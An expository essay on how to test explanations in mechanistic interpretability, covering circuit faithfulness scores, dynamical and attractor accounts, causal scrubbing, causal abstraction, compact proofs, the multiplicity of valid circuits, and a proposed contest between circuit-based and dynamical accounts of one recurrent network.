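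An explanation is especially convincing when it predicts a failure. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* treats a single attention head as a recurrence that predicts the next value of a series from a weighted sum of past values. Softmax weights can't be negative, so every past value enters the sum with the same sign. But an oscillation with a period of 12 steps follows the rule $x_{t+1} = 1.73x_t - x_{t-1}$, which has one positive and one negative coefficient. A head given only the last two values therefore can't reproduce this oscillation, and the paper reports that attention smooths such series too much. The prediction requires both a fact about one component, the softmax, and a description of how the series moves.

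Successful interventions support narrower claims than researchers often make. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If changing an activation makes a model refuse a request, the experiment shows that this edit changes refusal on the tested prompts, but not that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism or that the edit will work against new jailbreaks.

### A score for circuits

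Arora and colleagues scored a circuit's faithfulness by the share of the full model's preference for the right answer that it recovers. Suppose that the full model prefers the right name by a logit difference of 3.5, the circuit alone by 3.0, and the model with every component disabled by −0.5. The score is

$$\frac{\text{circuit} - \text{baseline}}{\text{model} - \text{baseline}} = \frac{3.0 - (-0.5)}{3.5 - (-0.5)} = 0.875$$

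The score depends heavily on the baseline. If a less disruptive way of disabling components left a baseline of 2.5 and the circuit still reached 3.0, its score would be only 0.5. Averages can also hide errors. If the model's logit difference is 3.5 on every prompt, a circuit that gives 1.5 on half of them and 5.5 on the rest gets a perfect average score, although it is off by 2 on every prompt.

A circuit can also score above 1 by leaving out components that work against the right answer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore use two measures in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They plot faithfulness for circuits of many sizes against the share of the model's connections included. The first measure is the area under this curve, which rewards circuits that perform the task well, and the second is the area between the curve and 1, which penalises any departure from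 the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends the second measure for researchers who want to explain the model's full algorithm, including unwanted behaviour.

On the indirect-object task, the best methods came within 0.01 to 0.03 of a perfect 0 on the second measure in all four models, while random circuits scored about 0.7. For Llama 3.1 8B on hard science questions, the best score was 0.18. These results show progress in finding circuits, but they are weaker evidence that the circuits are small, because half of the measured range covers circuits with more than half of the model's connections.

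The completeness test disables only the circuit and scores the rest of the model on the same scale. A logit difference of 0.3 gives a score of 0.2, meaning the rest of the model can do a fifth of the task without the circuit.

### Scores for a moving state

A dynamical account replaces the network's state $h$ with a shorter description $z = \varphi(h)$, such as a position along a line, and gives a rule $G$ for how $z$ moves. If $F$ is the network's own update rule, the error for one step is

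$$\|\varphi(F(h,x)) - G(\varphi(h),x)\|$$

The error is zero when the current reduced state is enough to predict the next one exactly. An automaton must meet this condition to match a network's internal steps. Predicting no change is a good baseline, as it was for the matrix that Kayal and Dashti fitted across the layers of Qwen2.5-3B.

The same error per step can be harmless in one network and serious in another. Suppose $G$ is off by 0.05 at each step. Near an attractor that shrinks errors to 0.17 of their size at each step, the total never exceeds about 0.06. Errors along a line attractor don't shrink, so over a 175-word review, random errors add up to about 0.66 and errors in a consistent direction add up to 8.75. Researchers should therefore also run $G$ over whole sequences without correcting it along the way.

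A claim about attractors also predicts what happens to disturbed states. If the slowest-fading direction has an eigenvalue of 0.8, about a third of a small push in that direction should remain after five steps. A push along a line attractor should remain in full, and researchers need to test that prediction separately.

These scores aren't directly comparable with those for circuits. Wang and colleagues tested their 26 heads with GPT-2's own weights, so they only had to specify which of the 144 heads to keep, which takes about 95 bits. The linearised sentiment network had to replace the LSTM's update rule with a new one, which is much harder. A fairer test would keep the LSTM's own rule and only move the state back onto the line after each word. Researchers could also make the circuit test harder by replacing each head with a short program that does what the head's label describes.

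### Swapping what should be interchangeable

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests a hypothesis by replacing activations in every way that the hypothesis implies is harmless. Suppose the hypothesis is that one part of a network checks only whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. A researcher should then be able to swap that part's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) for its activation on (8, 0, 4) without hurting performance. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get activations from random inputs. The method works backwards from the output and makes all these replacements in the same run. If performance drops, the hypothesis leaves out something that matters.

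Redwood prefers to replace activations with ones from other inputs, rather than with zeros or averages, because this removes the information about the current input while keeping values that the network normally produces. A weakness of the method is that a vague hypothesis passes easily because it permits few swaps, and one that treats every detail as important permits none. Redwood also acknowledges that the test can't eliminate every wrong hypothesis, because it checks which inputs a part treats as equivalent but not what the part's activation stands for.

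Causal scrubbing could also score a dynamical account if a researcher writes out the recurrent network step by step. If only the position along the line matters in a sentiment network, swapping the states of two reviews at the same position and then processing the rest of each review should leave the predictions unchanged. If one review has just reached the word "not", the swap should change the predictions, which would reveal the extra dimensions that handle negation.

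*Causal abstraction* is a more general theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. It requires that interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the system. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) show in *Causal Abstraction* that activation patching, circuit analysis and causal scrubbing can all be expressed in this theory.

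Mueller and colleagues tested whether language models add two-digit numbers by carrying. If a model does, some part of its state should hold the carry. The sum 17 + 25 has a carry of 1 and 30 + 47 has none, so copying the carry from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best method for locating the carry, distributed alignment search, produced the predicted answer at most 65% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, and no method exceeded 44% in Gemma-2-2B. On multiple-choice science questions, a variable for the position of the correct answer did much better, at up to 84% and 88% in the two models.

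The low scores suggest that these models don't add mainly by carrying, which fits the attribution graphs for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the scores don't show what the models do instead. As Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out, researchers have to decide which hypotheses to test, and may miss the real structure if they test the wrong ones.

The benchmark's test for variables accepts any invertible transformation of a hidden vector, so a researcher could submit a position on a curve, such as the one Claude uses to count characters. The test would score whether the model uses that position, but not a rule for how the position moves. The circuit test is even less suitable for such a rule because it requires a list of components and connections.

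The theory is broader than the benchmark. Geiger and colleagues allow models in which variables depend on each other in a loop, and abstract a sorting algorithm into a model whose solutions are all the sorted lists. Fixed points fit the same pattern, since they are the solutions of $h = F(h)$. But these solutions include unstable fixed points, such as 0 in the flip-flop neuron, so a researcher would still have to disturb the state to see which fixed points are stable.

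### Proofs that use the explanation

A stricter test is to use the explanation to prove something about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for small transformers that find the largest number in a list. Checking every input proves the exact accuracy but takes a long time. An explanation can shorten the proof by showing that the network gets many inputs right for the same reason, but if the explanation is inaccurate, the guaranteed accuracy drops. The test therefore measures an explanation's brevity by the length of the proof and its faithfulness by the guaranteed accuracy.

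Dynamical accounts are well suited to this test. For example, the flip-flop neuron keeps a stored 1 if its inputs never fall below −0.53. If $h$ is at least 0.708, its next value is at least $\tanh(2 \times 0.708 - 0.53) = 0.709$, so $h$ never drops below 0.708. This calculation covers input sequences of every length, whereas checking all 20-step sequences would take $10^{20}$ runs even with only ten possible inputs per step.

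Proofs can also help choose between explanations. Two papers had given different explanations of networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) gave their own in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* and used it to construct a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation. Nobody has proofs like these for large language models, where small approximation errors in many components quickly add up.

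### Eighty-five circuits for one gate

Several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), then examined every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that gave the right answer to every input without the rest of the network. On average, each could be read as a sequence of logic gates in about 536 ways.

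Starting from the algorithm didn't help, because even with only two candidate algorithms, the researchers found 159 ways to match an algorithm's steps to groups of neurons so that every intervention had the predicted effect. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several gates reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

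The count of 85 circuits probably overstates the problem for language models. The exclusive or has only four input combinations, apart from added noise, and a circuit passed if it got the answers right. Requiring a circuit to match a model's exact preferences over thousands of varied sentences would rule out many more candidates. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a connection that does very little. But Méloux and colleagues are right that supporters of larger circuits must show that the problem disappears at scale.

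Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues mention physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics start from different quantities but make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to change an output may be satisfied with any explanation that predicts the change, but someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability needs to know about every circuit that can produce it. A circuit explanation and an attractor explanation needn't compete, because they can describe the same computation at different levels of detail.

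### When the map does the work

The onion code is a good reason to allow nonlinear maps between a network's state and the variables of an explanation. But a sufficiently flexible map can match almost any algorithm to almost any network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this for networks that solve the task, under further assumptions. The most important is that different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer. The hidden state then identifies the input, so a complicated map can compute any algorithm's variables for that input. The proof also assumes that every possible output is reachable from some hidden state, so the map can always select a state that produces the output the algorithm requires.

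In experiments, such maps worked even on networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used them to align a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task with Pythia language models that had random weights. Interventions on the algorithm's one internal variable, which records the order of the names, had the predicted effect 100% of the time. Linear maps did much worse on untrained models and improved roughly as the models learned the task. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

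Testing on new inputs is a partial defence. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, it no longer worked well, as we would expect of a map that had merely memorised the right edits. A simple map that works on new names, sentence forms and combinations of interventions is much better evidence, though nobody has a principled rule for how complicated a map can be before it stops being an explanation.

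Recurrent networks offer another defence. Sutter and colleagues allow a different map at every layer, and they leave models with loops to future work. Suppose that a researcher must instead use the same smooth, invertible map $g$ at every time step. If $G$ is its matrix of derivatives at a fixed point, the Jacobian $J$ there becomes

$$J' = G J G^{-1}$$

which has the same eigenvalues as $J$. Such a map can't create or remove fixed points either. A flip-flop neuron with two attractors therefore can't be made to match a memory with three, however complicated the map is. This restriction only helps if researchers test states throughout the relevant region, since a map could still be fitted to a short list of states. It also doesn't determine what each attractor stands for.

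### Does an explanation need parts?

Philosophers disagree about whether a model that predicts a system's motion explains anything. Their standard example is the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model of people moving both index fingers back and forth. At low speeds, people can move them in parallel or as mirror images. As they speed up, the parallel pattern suddenly gives way to the mirror-image one. The model describes the difference in phase $\phi$ between the fingers:

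$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi$$

The mirror-image pattern is $\phi = 0$ and the parallel one is $\phi = 180°$. Near 180°, a small disturbance grows at the rate $a - 4b$, so the parallel pattern is stable only while $b > a/4$. Moving faster lowers $b$ relative to $a$, and the parallel pattern disappears when $b/a$ falls below 1/4.

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), Kaplan and Craver argue that such a model only describes the behaviour. In their view, a model explains the behaviour only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the underlying mechanism, and its equations to causal relations among them. The phase difference is a property of the fingers' behaviour, and the model doesn't identify anything in the nervous system that produces it.

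Silberstein and Chemero deny that every explanation needs such a mapping. They argue that some biological systems can't be divided into parts with separate functions, and that a dynamical model can explain these systems by showing how their behaviour would differ under other conditions. The finger model makes new predictions. With $a = 1$, lowering $b$ from 1 to 0.3 reduces the recovery rate from 3 to 0.2, so people should take 15 times as long to recover from a small disturbance just before the switch. Experiments did find slower recovery near the switch. Kaplan and Craver can accept this result because they don't deny that descriptions can predict.

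In a trained network, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A position on a line attractor is a combination of the activities of the network's units, and a researcher can change that position and observe the effect. If combinations of units count as parts, the line attractor meets Kaplan and Craver's requirement, while a curve fitted only to the network's outputs still would not.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly distinguish explanations that give the same outputs as a network from those that also match its intermediate activations, and they count only causal and mechanistic explanations as mechanistic interpretability. A dynamical account that predicts the state at every step could meet this standard. They also treat a good explanation as a kind of compression, but not every compression qualifies,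 since a zip file is shorter than the original file but no easier to understand.

### Adding on a circle

Modular addition works like a clock: on a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 = 3. Small transformers trained on it are unusually well understood. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer places each number $a$ at an angle $wa$ on a few circles, each with its own frequency $w$. The network then scores each possible answer $c$ approximately by

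$$\sum_w \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

which is highest at the correct answer.

The geometric description is short, covers every pair of numbers, and predicts that the network needs only a few frequencies. Redwood Research recounts that deleting these frequencies greatly increased the network's errors, while deleting randomly chosen others had no effect. A list of neurons and the number pairs they respond to would take far longer to read and wouldn't suggest this experiment.

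But the circles alone don't determine how the network adds. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks with similar circles can use different algorithms. One multiplies sines and cosines to add the two angles. The other starts by averaging the two points, and the average has length

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|$$

On a unit circle with 12 evenly spaced numbers, 2 and 6 are 120° apart, so the average of their vectors has length 0.5 and points to 4. Doubling that angle gives their sum, 8. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their vectors average to zero and this circle provides no information about their sum. A network that averages should therefore produce less certain outputs when its two numbers are nearly opposite on its main circles, while one that multiplies should not.

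To predict this difference, a researcher has to know which operation the network's components perform on the circles, because the components determined which pairs of numbers would be difficult. The geometry showed which quantities were worth following.

### Testing both accounts on one network

Modular addition involves no long memory, so it can't test what attractors add to an explanation based on components. A better test would use a small recurrent network that reads the flip-flop instructions as text and stores three bits. The network has to recognise the instructions, which suits a circuit explanation, and preserve the bits despite noise, which suits a dynamical one.

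Two teams would receive the same weights, training data and time. Each would submit a program of limited length that predicts the network's output probabilities after an intervention. The programs couldn't contain a copy of the network. After both teams had submitted their programs, a third team would choose the interventions at random: deleting units, moving the state by different amounts, weakening groups of connections by 10% to 50%, and changing how far apart the writes are. Some test strings would be much longer than any in training.

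The third team would score each program by how much of a baseline's error it removes. The baseline would use the network's ordinary inputs and outputs and the size of the intervention, but no information from inside the network. Scoring each kind of intervention separately would show where an account works, and repeating the contest on networks trained from other random seeds would show whether the result holds for more than one network. A third program that combined both accounts within the same length limit would test whether they predict better together. If it did no better than the dynamical program on deletions, for example, the list of components would have added nothing there.
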